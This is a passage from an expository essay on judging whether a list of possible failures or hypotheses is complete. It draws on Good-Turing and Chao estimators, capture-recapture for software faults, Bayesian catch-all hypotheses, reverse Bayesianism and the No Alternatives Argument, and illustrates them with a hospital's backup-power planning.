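Grant and Quiggin illustrate this with the sale of a firm. The buyer knows of a business opportunity that might raise the firm's value but is unaware of a possible lawsuit. The owner knows about the lawsuit but is unaware of the opportunity. Each thinks the other is missing something, so each is eager to trade at the agreed price, although the sale only moves money from one to the other. If the buyer infers from the owner's oversight that the buyer has probably overlooked something too, the buyer has a reason to refuse. This would not justify refusing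 every trade, because the two may still value the firm differently even if both are fully aware.

Smithson notes that we can attribute an unknown unknown to someone else but cannot identify one of our own. He recommends spending time with people whose knowledge differs enough from ours that they can point out what we have missed. Most people instead choose friends who share their beliefs, and therefore their blind spots. We can infer from other people's oversights that we probably have some too, but this can mislead us if our colleagues share our blind spots, because engineers who all overlook the same fault will not notice it in one another.

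### The Small World Principle

If past surprises were always a reason to expect more, a cautious player might never act. Grant and Quiggin therefore propose a rule for when to disregard the possibility of having missed something. They call a proposition relevant if whether it is true affects the value of the rest of the game to the player. They then measure the complexity of the rest of the game. Any measure will do if it is zero when the game is over, falls as the player moves and learns, and does not fall when the player becomes aware of more branches.

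Under Grant and Quiggin's Small World Principle, players may treat their belief that they are aware of every relevant proposition as justified by induction whenever the rest of the game seems to them no more complex than some fixed limit. The evidence is a record of having foreseen everything relevant in problems of that size. For example, a player might have noticed that earlier surprises always came to light at least five moves before they mattered. If the game now has only four moves left, the player can reasonably plan as though nothing is missing. Grant and Quiggin admit that the principle cannot guarantee against surprises.

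A weakness of the rule is that it uses the complexity of the game the player perceives. By their third condition, a player who is unaware of many branches never perceives a more complex game than a better-informed player does, and usually perceives a simpler one. The rule is therefore most likely to reassure players who have overlooked the most. Engineers who have never thought about software may see the controllers as two simple switches and conclude that they are well within the limit. A record of past problems protects against this only if those problems involved similar equipment and somebody later checked what the engineers had missed.

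### Whether the support ever runs out

Read literally, the proof of Proposition 4 implies that a long period without surprises never weakens the support for expecting one. One past surprise is enough to meet the first condition for support. For the second, Grant and Quiggin rely on the claim that a player can never know that nothing was missing. A hospital whose only surprise was in 1980 would then have as much support for expecting another as a hospital that has one every month. In this form, the induction resembles the belief in Watkins's haunted house, which no number of quiet nights can weaken.

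The second condition is also less secure than the proof suggests. The proof relies on Proposition 3, but under that proposition players always believe that nothing is missing. Suppose the engineers discover the software fault in March and nothing new by December. Looking back in December, they find nothing that they have learned since July. By the rules of the model, they therefore believe that they were aware of everything in July. This violates the second condition, so the support disappears after a single period without discoveries. In their informal discussion, Grant and Quiggin make an exception for recent periods of this kind, but their definition does not include it.

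It would be more reasonable for the support to weaken gradually. Laplace's rule in its general form gives a probability of (s+1)/(n+2) that next year will bring a surprise, if s of the past n years did. After surprises in five of ten years, this is 6/12, or 0.5. After forty more years without one, it is 6/52, or about 0.12. A low probability of a surprise next year is still not the same as a low probability that something is missing. (Statisticians also have methods for estimating how many kinds of thing a sample has missed.)

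Finding the software fault is evidence that the engineers overlook things, but it also leaves one fewer thing for them to overlook. If a plan never changed and had exactly thirteen failure modes, finding the thirteenth would give the engineers reason to expect a fourteenth, even though none existed. Grant and Quiggin give the example of a person aged 20, who has always been younger than 21 but soon will not be. But a real hospital replaces its equipment and updates its software, so new failure modes can arise as the engineers discover old ones.

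### Whether the overlooked possibilities matter

Proposition 4 supports only the claim that the player is unaware of some proposition. That proposition might be that pigeons are nesting on the roof of the generator room, which nobody has noticed and which does not affect the power supply. The board needs a record of surprises that were failure modes to conclude that the engineers have probably overlooked a failure mode, and a record of serious surprises to conclude that they have overlooked a serious one.

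Grant and Quiggin's own two applications require further assumptions of this kind. In one, a decision-maker chooses between a well-understood development project and several research projects that look worse given everything currently foreseen. They show that funding research within a set budget can still be worthwhile if unforeseen discoveries are on average worth more than that budget. In the other, a regulator has a safe option and rejects any alternative that might bring unpleasant surprises. This is worthwhile if the alternative the regulator would otherwise have chosen has a lower expected value than the safe option once every possibility is taken into account.

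Both decision-makers have the same reason to think that they are unaware of something, but one should take a chance and the other should not. Whether to take the chance depends on whether surprises tend to be good or bad, which neither can calculate from the possibilities they already know. Grant and Quiggin suggest judging a rule by how well it has worked in similar situations, which is another induction.

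### What the engineers can tell the board

After the blackout, the hospital has thirteen entries on its list and has had one serious surprise, which came from the controllers' software. The engineers therefore have some reason to expect another fault in the software, especially after the next update, but much less reason to expect a new kind of fault in the diesel engines. If the hospital's earlier surprises had all been harmless, the board would have less reason to spend money preparing for another.

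The insurer's list gives the engineers a second reason for doubt. If it leaves out a real danger, the engineers have found that another competent group overlooked something. This is only one case, and Grant and Quiggin allow that one player may be better than another at a given problem. The engineers may know the building better than the insurer does, but the insurer has seen claims from many hospitals. The insurer's list has two entries that the engineers' original list lacked. If either is a real danger other than the software fault, the engineers had overlooked it, and the insurer can tell them what it is.

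For a short, simple task, the engineers can reasonably ignore the possibility that they have missed something. If they have replaced batteries of the same type fifty times without an unforeseen problem, they can plan the next replacement for only the problems they know about. Approving the whole backup plan for the next ten years is different, because it covers new software, new staff and outages longer than any the hospital has had. For that plan, they can tell the board that they have probably missed something and that the controllers are a likely place for it, even though they cannot give an example.

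## Estimating how many kinds of failure have not yet been seen

The hospital's engineers can judge how much they have missed from only one serious surprise. The hospital as a whole has a much longer record, because staff file a report whenever something goes wrong. Statisticians can use such a record to estimate the probability that the next report will be of a kind nobody has reported before, even though they cannot describe that kind.

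### The chance that the next incident is new

Suppose a safety officer has sorted the hospital's 1,000 incident reports by kind. Falls and late medicines account for hundreds of reports, but 20 kinds appear once and 10 appear twice.

Shuffle the reports and look at the last one. Its kind is missing from the other 999 only if it is the sole report of its kind. This is true of 20 of the 1,000 reports, so the probability is 20/1,000, or 2 per cent. If incidents keep arriving in the same way, report 1,001 stands in almost the same relation to the first 1,000 as the last shuffled report does to the other 999. With n observations and f₁ kinds seen exactly once,

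P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ f₁/n

This is the Good-Turing estimate. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) traces the idea to Alan Turing's code-breaking work at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. I. J. Good, Turing's statistical assistant there, published the theory afterwards. Laplace's rule of succession uses only how often a given event has occurred, but Turing realised that the number of kinds seen once, twice and so on also matters. We learn almost nothing about unseen kinds from the number of falls, but many one-off incidents in a record suggest that there are more kinds to come.

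"New" here means missing from the record, but a completeness claim is about a list. Two British studies compared incident reports with lists that hospital staff had made using failure mode and effects analysis, a method of going through a process step by step and listing what could go wrong. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a team that listed 36 failure modes for lung radiotherapy. Of 38 incidents reported over two years, 13 matched none of them. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) covers two teams that analysed the use of two antibiotics. The teams had not listed the kind of failure involved in 9 of 22 reported incidents. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, the most common failure in the reports.

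A hospital can correct such omissions by adding every kind in its record to its list. Any unlisted incident must then also be new to the record, so the estimated probability of one is at most 2 per cent in the example. The estimate would be higher for the radiotherapy service, because two of its unlisted incidents, a communication error and a technical fault, were apparently the only ones of their kind. These two alone give an estimate of 2/38, or 5 per cent.

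### How many kinds are missing

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate the number of unseen kinds from the number seen once, f₁, and the number seen twice, f₂:

unseen kinds ≥ f₁²/(2f₂)

For the hospital, this gives 20 × 20/(2 × 10) = 20.

The formula is easiest to understand if all the rare kinds are equally common, each appearing λ times on average in a record of this length. By the standard formula for rare events, the numbers of kinds that appear zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number of unseen kinds therefore equals the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. In the example λ is 1, so each unseen kind has a probability of 1/1,000 per incident, and the 20 unseen kinds together account for the 2 per cent from the Good-Turing estimate.

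There can be many more unseen kinds if some are rarer than others. Two hundred unseen kinds, each with a probability of 1/10,000, would also have a combined probability of 2 per cent. This is why Chao's figure is a lower bound. According to *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, Chao proved that the bound holds as samples become very large. In a single sample, chance can push the figure above the true number. If 26 kinds, instead of 20, had appeared once, the Good-Turing estimate would rise from 2 to 2.6 per cent, but Chao's would rise from 20 to 34.

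A lower bound on the number of unseen kinds can be evidence that a list is incomplete, but not that it is complete. If no kind appears exactly once, Chao's formula gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of any list. *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity* gives the intuition that undetected kinds are unlikely when every known kind has appeared at least twice. This is reasonable for kinds about as common as the rarest ones seen, but a kind with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly be missing from 1,000 reports regardless of how often the known kinds appeared.

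Good and Toulmin, in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, estimated how many new kinds a longer record would reveal. If the hospital collects t times as many further reports as it already has, the expected number of new kinds is about

tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − t⁴f₄ + …

For 100 more reports, t (the number of new reports divided by the number already collected) is 0.1, and the estimate is about 2 new kinds of failure. For 3,000 more, t is 3, and each kind seen exactly four times subtracts 81 from the estimate. Good and Toulmin warned that, without some modification, the estimate is generally useless once the enlarged sample is more than twice as large as the original.

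The Good-Turing estimate is also less reliable when the sample is small, and no correction can fully make up for the missing observations. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) proposes moving the estimate towards one half, and moving it further when kinds seen once dominate the sample. This made the estimate more stable in the paper's experiments. In its worked example, with 15 observations and three kinds seen once, the correction changes the estimate from 0.200 to 0.204, when the true value is 0.210.

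### Faults that inspectors missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If a quarter of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers began applying capture-recapture to inspections in 1992. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and a fault that two of them find counts as recaptured. In the simplest form of the method, if one inspector finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. The inspectors have found 16 different faults, so about four remain.

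*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) checked such estimates against known totals. It used inspections by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. The NASA documents each contained 15 to 18 faults that had been found during later development and that the experimenters had put back. Other documents, written for teaching, each contained 27 to 29. Six to eight people had read each document, so Briand and colleagues could calculate what every possible group of two or more of them would have estimated.

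The estimates were mostly too low. For groups of two inspectors, the median errors of three standard estimators were 36, 45 and 52 per cent. An underestimate of 45 per cent means estimating about 10 faults in a document with 18. For groups of three, the median errors were 28 to 34 per cent. Chao's estimators came closer on average but were sometimes far too high. Briand and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The true errors may have been larger, because the known totals for the NASA documents left out any faults that later development had also missed.

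The estimates are low mainly because some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose a document has 10 easy faults and 10 hard ones, and an inspector has a 90% chance of finding each easy fault and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Two inspectors will each find about 10 faults, with about 8.2 in common. The formula gives a total of 10 × 10/8.2, or about 12. Together the inspectors have found nearly 12, so they would conclude that almost nothing is left, when about eight faults remain.

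For four or more experienced inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommended an estimator that allows for such differences between faults. They also tried multiplying low estimates by a correction factor calculated from other documents, but this failed because the size of the error varied too much between documents.

An older method, proposed by Mills in 1972, is to plant artificial faults in the software and see what share of them the testers find. WHO's teams looked for chickenpox for a similar reason, to learn whether they would have found smallpox. Mills's method fails if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones, and critics quoted by Briand and colleagues thought they usually were.

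### Probabilities for kinds nobody has imagined

On the usual Bayesian account, people assign probabilities to all possible outcomes in advance and revise them as evidence arrives. Zabell asks how they can do this when they do not know what the outcomes are. A traveller who comes across a giant panda, for example, may never have considered whether such an animal existed, which is different from having thought it impossible.

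In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule that sets aside some probability for kinds not yet seen. Zabell explains the rule with an urn that contains one black ball and perhaps some coloured ones. Anyone who draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour, and anyone who draws the black ball puts it back with a ball of a new colour. If the urn starts with only the black ball, the probability of a new colour after N draws is 1/(N + 1). If the black ball has a weight of θ instead of 1, the probability is θ/(N + θ).

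De Morgan gave no clear justification for the rule, but Zabell finds one in the work of the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman. People who cannot name the kinds in advance can still say which observations were of the same kind. After ten incidents, for example, they might note that the first and seventh were alike, and that the second, fifth and tenth were alike. They can assign probabilities to such groupings before seeing any incidents. If only the sizes of the groups matter, and not the order in which the incidents arrived, a natural prior for someone ignorant of the kinds leads to θ/(N + θ).

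The value of θ needs some basis, as does the prior for "never fails". After 1,000 reports, a θ of 1 gives a 0.1 per cent probability of a new kind, however many kinds have appeared only once. Smithson (2019), in *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces*, notes that there are very few guidelines for forming beliefs when the list of outcomes is incomplete.

With θ set to about 20, the urn model fits the hospital's record. It gives the same 2 per cent as the Good-Turing estimate and predicts about 20 kinds seen once and 10 seen twice. But the urn never runs out of new colours, so the record fits a world with infinitely many unseen kinds as well as it fits one with 20. Chao's formula can give a minimum, but these counts alone cannot give a maximum.

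### When the record misleads

These methods assume that the source of the incidents is stable, that the incidents are independent draws from it, and that people agree on how to sort them into kinds. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that even then, without further assumptions about how common the different kinds are, no method of estimating the probability of unseen kinds is sure to bring its percentage error towards zero as the sample grows.

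A new plan has no record. If the hospital replaces its diesel generators with a gas turbine, n is zero and the Good-Turing estimate is undefined. The board could use another hospital's turbine record, but the estimate would then apply to that hospital's staff and wiring.

A record goes out of date when the environment changes. A software update may add ten failure modes overnight, but the estimate will still be 2 per cent the next morning because nobody has reported them yet.

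An opponent who adapts can make the estimate misleadingly low. Suppose the reports are about thefts from the hospital pharmacy, and the hospital now guards against every method in its record. Thieves then have a reason to choose a method not in the record. The next successful theft will probably be of a new kind, even though the formula still gives a 2 per cent chance of that.

Dependence between observations does not always harm the estimates so much. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to find faults. He treated each input as an animal and the path it takes through the code as its species. The fuzzer he used, AFL, chooses new inputs based partly on what earlier ones revealed, so the inputs are not independent. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates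 still had reasonably low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew. But they apply to the inputs that the fuzzer tends to generate, and an attacker can choose others.

Simple record-keeping mistakes can distort the estimate more. If two nurses each report every incident and nobody merges the reports, no kind of failure appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero.

The result also depends on how finely the safety officer sorts the reports. If the officer treats every incident as unique, all 1,000 kinds appear once and the estimate is 100 per cent. If the officer puts every incident in a single category, the estimate is zero. Sensible categories lie between these extremes, but the officer still has some choice. The radiotherapy team counted an undeliverable treatment plan as one failure mode, although Gilmore and Rowbottom point out that it could have many causes.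 The hospital should settle its categories before it counts, for the same reason that Popper wanted the meaning of a claim settled before a test.

### Why rare surprises can do most of the harm

The 2 per cent is a share of incidents, and the corresponding share of harm can be much larger. Suppose a familiar incident costs the hospital £1,000 on average and an incident of a new kind costs £100,000. The expected cost of the next incident is then 0.98 × £1,000 = £980 from familiar kinds plus 0.02 × £100,000 = £2,000 from new ones, so new kinds account for about two thirds of the total.

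New kinds of failure may also be harmless, and counting kinds does not show whether they are. Briand and colleagues, for example, counted all software faults equally, whatever their severity. There is some reason to fear that new kinds will be worse than average, because the hospital has had a chance to prepare for the familiar ones. A record of minor incidents gives little idea of how bad a new one could be, and of the 38 radiotherapy incidents, 34 were near misses or breaches of procedure and the other four were minor.

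The safety officer could apply the Good-Turing estimate to serious incidents alone. Suppose ten of the 1,000 incidents were serious, and four of these were the only serious incident of their kind. The estimate is then a 4/10, or 40 per cent, probability that the next serious incident will be of a kind that has not caused serious harm before. With only ten serious incidents, one more or one fewer such kind would change the estimate to 50 or 30 per cent.

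## Whether failing to think of alternatives is evidence that there are none

Many teams have no record of past incidents to count, and know only that capable people tried to think of another possibility and couldn't. How much evidence this provides that no other possibility exists depends on the probability that the truth is something nobody has listed, and Bayes' theorem does not supply that probability.

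### The catch-all in Bayes' theorem

One night the hospital's lights go out for forty seconds and come back on without anyone touching anything. The engineers draw up a list of possible causes, H₁ to Hₙ. The probabilities of all the hypotheses have to add up to 1, so they need one more in case the true cause is not on the list. This is the catch-all hypothesis, C: "none of the listed causes is responsible". With E for the forty-second blackout, Bayes' theorem uses the total

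P(E) = P(H₁)P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ)P(E | Hₙ) + P(C)P(E | C)

The engineers can estimate how likely a sticking switch, or any other listed cause, is to produce a blackout like this one. The last term is harder because they have to choose P(C) without knowing what C contains, and P(E | C) has no definite value. C covers some faults that would almost certainly cause such a blackout and countless others that would almost never do so. P(E | C) is an average over all of them, and the engineers cannot average over faults they have not thought of.

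Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.1 and the listed causes together contribute 0.02 to P(E). Writing x for P(E | C), the probability that the cause is unlisted is

P(C | E) = 0.1x/(0.02 + 0.1x)

| x, the probability of the blackout under the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.83 |

Nothing the engineers know rules out any of these rows. The posteriors of the listed causes are also uncertain, because P(E) is the denominator for all of them. If the sticking switch contributes 0.015 of the 0.02, its posterior could be anything from 0.13 to 0.75.

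Leaving out the catch-all removes the problem by giving every unlisted cause a probability of zero, which no later evidence could raise. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths, a principle he called Cromwell's rule.

### Doing without the missing number

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed reserving some probability for the catch-all without specifying how much. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) trace the idea's later history in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each getting its prior from what is left. He worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller priors. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new theory gets half of what remains, the tenth gets less than 0.0001. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this cannot happen if nobody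 has given the catch-all a number. That is true, but then nobody can tell the hospital's board how probable an unlisted cause is.

Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 that scientists compare the listed hypotheses only with one another. In the ratio of two posteriors, P(E) cancels:

P(H₁ | E)/P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁)P(E | H₁)/(P(H₂)P(E | H₂))

If the sticking switch contributes 0.015 and flat batteries 0.005, the switch is three times as probable as the batteries, whatever the catch-all contains. This is enough to decide which of the two to inspect first, though both may still be improbable.

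Wenmackers and Romeijn show how misleading such a comparison can be. A food inspector tests five dishes from a kitchen for salmonella. She expects 1 per cent of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20 per cent if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and one in 3,125 for a careless one. With equal priors, she should think a careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as a careful one. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated and turn positive whatever they touch. The result would be certain if they were, so with equal priors for all three hypotheses, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

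Before she thought of the strips, she calculated a probability of 0.9999997 for the careless-kitchen hypothesis. Her arithmetic was right, but she had assumed that one of her two hypotheses was true.

Under Wenmackers and Romeijn's "open-minded Bayesianism", the inspector should treat all her ordinary probabilities as conditional on the truth being on her list of hypotheses. When a new hypothesis occurs to her, she gives it a prior retroactively, taken from the catch-all's probability, and works out what the old evidence implies for it. The ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that people can use their method only to work out what to believe on the supposition that the truth is on the list.

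They also leave open when to look for a new hypothesis, though they suggest it is a warning sign if the evidence was very improbable under every hypothesis on the list and other possible evidence would not have been. The second condition is needed because a blackout of exactly 40.3 seconds is improbable under any hypothesis, since the description is so detailed.

Under standard conditions, a Bayesian who starts with the true hypothesis among those considered will eventually predict as well as someone who knew it all along. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee. People can keep inventing false hypotheses to fit data they already have, and if each gets full credit for the fit, the true one may never stay more probable than the false ones. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving hypotheses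 added later no advantage for fitting old data. Under that rule, the five positive tests would not favour the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated. The inspector would have to try a strip on something she knew to be clean, which seems a reasonable requirement for a hypothesis that someone thought of only after seeing the results.

### Keeping the old ratios

Economists reached a similar rule from assumptions about choice. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010), a state of the world assigns a consequence to every available act. Two acts and two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, while discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8. People can also discover that an act may lead to a consequence they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama, for example, stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls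 of water to keep ants out, without realising that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried yellow fever.

Karni and Vierø assume that new states do not change a person's preference between two acts that differ only in the old ones. With the usual axioms of expected utility and a stable attitude to known risks, this implies that for any two old states s and t to which the person gave positive probability,

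P_old(s)/P_old(t) = P_new(s)/P_new(t)

Reverse Bayesianism gets its name because it adds new states and scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning removes states and scales up the rest. Suppose the engineers give a sticking switch a probability of 0.6 and flat batteries 0.4, and then think of a software fault and give it 0.2. The first two probabilities fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2.

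Karni and Vierø acknowledge that the rule does not supply the 0.2, but reply that the ordinary Bayesian model doesn't supply its priors either. They later modelled people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine (Karni and Vierø 2016). In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, Vierø (2021) gives such a person an extra consequence, "none of the above", and describes the probability of a discovery as the person's sense of ignorance. In principle, an economist could infer that probability from what the hospital's board would pay for equipment useful only in an emergency nobody has foreseen. The result would show the board's belief about how much it has missed, which could be wrong.

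Even the assumption that the relative probabilities of known possibilities stay constant when a new one is added is doubtful. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes someone whose partner claims to be working late but turns up at the house of a close friend. The person concludes that the two are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party, which the person hadn't thought of. An affair now seems less probable relative to an innocent friendship, although the person had already considered both.

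Something similar can happen at the hospital. After a blackout, the engineers think it equally probable that the generators never started and that they ran but the switch stuck. Then they think of the software fault and give it a probability of 0.2, leaving 0.4 for an engine fault and 0.4 for the switch. The software fault would lock the controllers, which would also stop the generators from starting, so the probability that the generators never started is now 0.6. The ratio between the engine fault and the switch is still 1, but the ratio between the two original statements has risen from 1 to 1.5.

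A defender of reverse Bayesianism can divide the change into two steps, first becoming aware of the new possibility with all ratios intact and then revising the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, because nothing happens between the steps that could justify the revision. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but holds that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results. But Steele and Stefánsson allow that it may hold for rival theories that exclude one another, and that it describes cases where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. A list of separate causes for one blackout is often close to such a case.

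Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that the catch-all makes sense to the person using it. To define "everything else", the engineers would have to subtract the listed possibilities from a complete set, and they have no access to such a set. But Steele and Stefánsson admit that people have beliefs about many things they cannot spell out, so the argument may also rule out beliefs that people do have. When the board member asks whether there is anything else, the question seems to make sense.

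### What Darwin did not think of

Kyle Stanford argues that in some sciences the catch-all deserves a large share of the probability. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, but this inference is reliable only if the true theory was among those they considered. According to New Books Network's *P. Kyle Stanford, "Exceeding Our Grasp"*, a summary of his 2006 book, scientists have repeatedly been able to conceive of only a fraction of the theories their evidence would have amply supported.

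His main examples concern heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin published a theory he called pangenesis, in which every part of the body gives off tiny particles called gemmules. These collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. On this theory, a mother's hand helps to cause her child's hand.

The mother's hand and her child's could also resemble each other because both develop from material that passes down the family line, which the mother's body only carries. The two hands would then have a common cause, and neither would produce the other. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford identifies this as the crucial possibility that Darwin missed. He argues that Darwin never conceived of it, rather than considering and rejecting it.

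Francis Galton tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits of different breeds and then breeding from them. If gemmules travelled in the blood, the offspring should have shown traces of the foreign breed, but they didn't. Galton then developed his own common-cause theory. Darwin read it in 1875 and wrote to Galton that it was extremely difficult to understand.

August Weismann, who later built an influential theory on inherited material of this kind, also missed an alternative. He thought the material must break up as the body develops, so that each cell keeps only the part it needs. He did not imagine that every cell could keep all of it and that different cells could use different parts, which is roughly what biologists now believe.

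Stanford requires that the missed theory in such cases was well supported by the evidence of its day and that scientists later took it seriously enough to adopt it. This excludes far-fetched inventions that fit any data. He infers from a history of such cases that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too. Like Grant and Quiggin's induction from past surprises, the argument provides no information about what the alternatives are.

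Darwin may be an unrepresentative example. He first worked out pangenesis in the 1840s, and according to *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010) it no longer fitted the newer science of the cell when he published it. Galton had an alternative within a decade. One person's failure to conceive of an alternative therefore does not show that a whole scientific community would also fail to. Ruhmkorff, in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, finds two answers to this objection inadequate. He adds that Stanford has given no evidence that theories accepted today are likely to have plausible unconceived rivals.

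In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén starts from the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". He argues that how likely a theory is to have unconceived rivals depends on factors such as the structure of the scientific community and how much time has passed. The idea of detection power applies to the search for theories too. Fifty independent laboratories that have spent decades trying to replace a theory are more likely to have found a good rival than one author defending his own theory.

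*Presume It Not* draws a different lesson from the same history. It argues that biologists have long known how risky it is to accept a theory merely because it is the best explanation available. Darwin himself called pangenesis a provisional hypothesis. This defends the biologists' judgement without denying that they missed the alternative. The paper also suggests looking for direct evidence of a cause, as Galton did with his rabbits, so that less depends on having thought of every rival explanation.

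### The No Alternatives Argument

Physicists sometimes reason in the opposite direction. String theorists cannot test their theory with any foreseeable experiment, yet some trust it partly because long efforts have produced no satisfactory rival. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether such a failure can be evidence for a theory H. They used four variables:

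- T: H is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F: scientists have looked hard for an alternative to H and have not found one.
- Y: the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them.
- D: how hard the problem is for the scientists working on it, given their abilities and resources.

To count as an alternative, a theory must satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions. A new value for one parameter does not make a new theory. The argument then rests on five assumptions:

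1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning F tells us nothing further about T.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Finding nothing never becomes more probable as alternatives become more numerous, or less probable as the problem gets harder.
4. T never becomes more probable as the number of alternatives rises.
5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that both have positive probability, the smaller makes T strictly more probable, and at some level of difficulty also makes F strictly more probable.

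Under these assumptions P(T | F) > P(T), so the failure confirms the theory. To see why, take two possible numbers of alternatives, i and k, with i smaller. Let tᵢ be the probability of T given i alternatives, and fᵢ the probability of F given i alternatives at some fixed level of difficulty. The difference that F makes to T is a weighted sum of terms of the form

(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ)

Both brackets are always at least zero, and for at least one pair both are positive. When a theory has few rivals, it is more likely to be right and a search for rivals is more likely to fail, so a failed search is evidence that the theory is right, and vice versa.

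The theorem still holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as that possibility has a probability below 1. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version that does not need the second assumption.

Dawid and colleagues give the Higgs mechanism as an example. From the 1980s particle physicists believed that nothing else could account for their data, and they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of the mechanism. They had no such confidence in any particular version of it, since the argument left open many ways of filling in the details.

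### How much a fruitless search is worth

People may also fail to find alternatives to a theory because the problem is too hard for them. Dawid and colleagues admit that the failure may confirm this explanation more strongly than it confirms the theory.

The hospital's case is simpler than the physicists' because the completeness claim is just that Y, the number of unlisted failure modes, is zero. Suppose the engineers think they are equally likely to be good or poor at this kind of search. If there are any unlisted failure modes, a good search has a 0.8 chance of finding at least one, and a poor search has a 0.05 chance. The engineers search and find none.

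| Prior that the list is complete | Posterior that it is complete | Posterior that the search was poor (prior 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.82 |

The theorem holds in every row, but in the last two the engineers learn mainly that they are probably bad at searching. Which effect is larger depends partly on the measure. In the third row, the probability of completeness rises by 0.06 and the probability of poor searching by 0.27, but relative to their priors the first rises more, by 62 per cent compared with 55 per cent.

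Dawid accepts this point in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), agreeing that someone who starts out thinking it very improbable that there are few alternatives will find the gain fairly insignificant. Tushar Menon goes further in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), arguing that the effect is significant only for implausibly tuned priors. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the priors the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field. That may be right, but someone must first establish that the field is successful.

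Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, since it cannot convince anyone who does not already believe that a theory can be confirmed without empirical evidence. An empiricist might deny that the number of rivals is relevant to whether a theory's predictions will come true, and so reject the fifth assumption. This objection does not apply to the hospital, because a list is complete by definition when it has no missing entries, so the number of missing entries is relevant to whether it is complete.

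In another respect the engineers are worse off than the physicists. If a physicist learns that a theory has only two rivals instead of two hundred, the theory is more likely to be right. An engineer's list is still incomplete if it is missing only two entries instead of two hundred, although the plan may well be safer.

Asking for the expected number of missing entries would not help much either. Dawid and colleagues prove that a person can be almost certain that there are few alternatives even when the expected number is infinite. For example, an engineer could be 99 per cent sure that at most two entries are missing and spread the remaining 1 per cent over 3, 4, 5 and so on, in proportion to 1/k² for each number k. The probabilities would add up to 1, but the expected number of missing entries would be infinite.

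Physicists who use the argument seldom rely on it alone. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) calls unconceived alternatives the argument's obvious weakness and holds that it needs support from other arguments. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) observes that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best of the available alternatives. This is close to Salmon's comparison of listed rivals.

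### A month spent looking for a thirteenth entry

Suppose that before anyone discovered the software fault, the engineers had spent a month trying and failing to think of a thirteenth entry.

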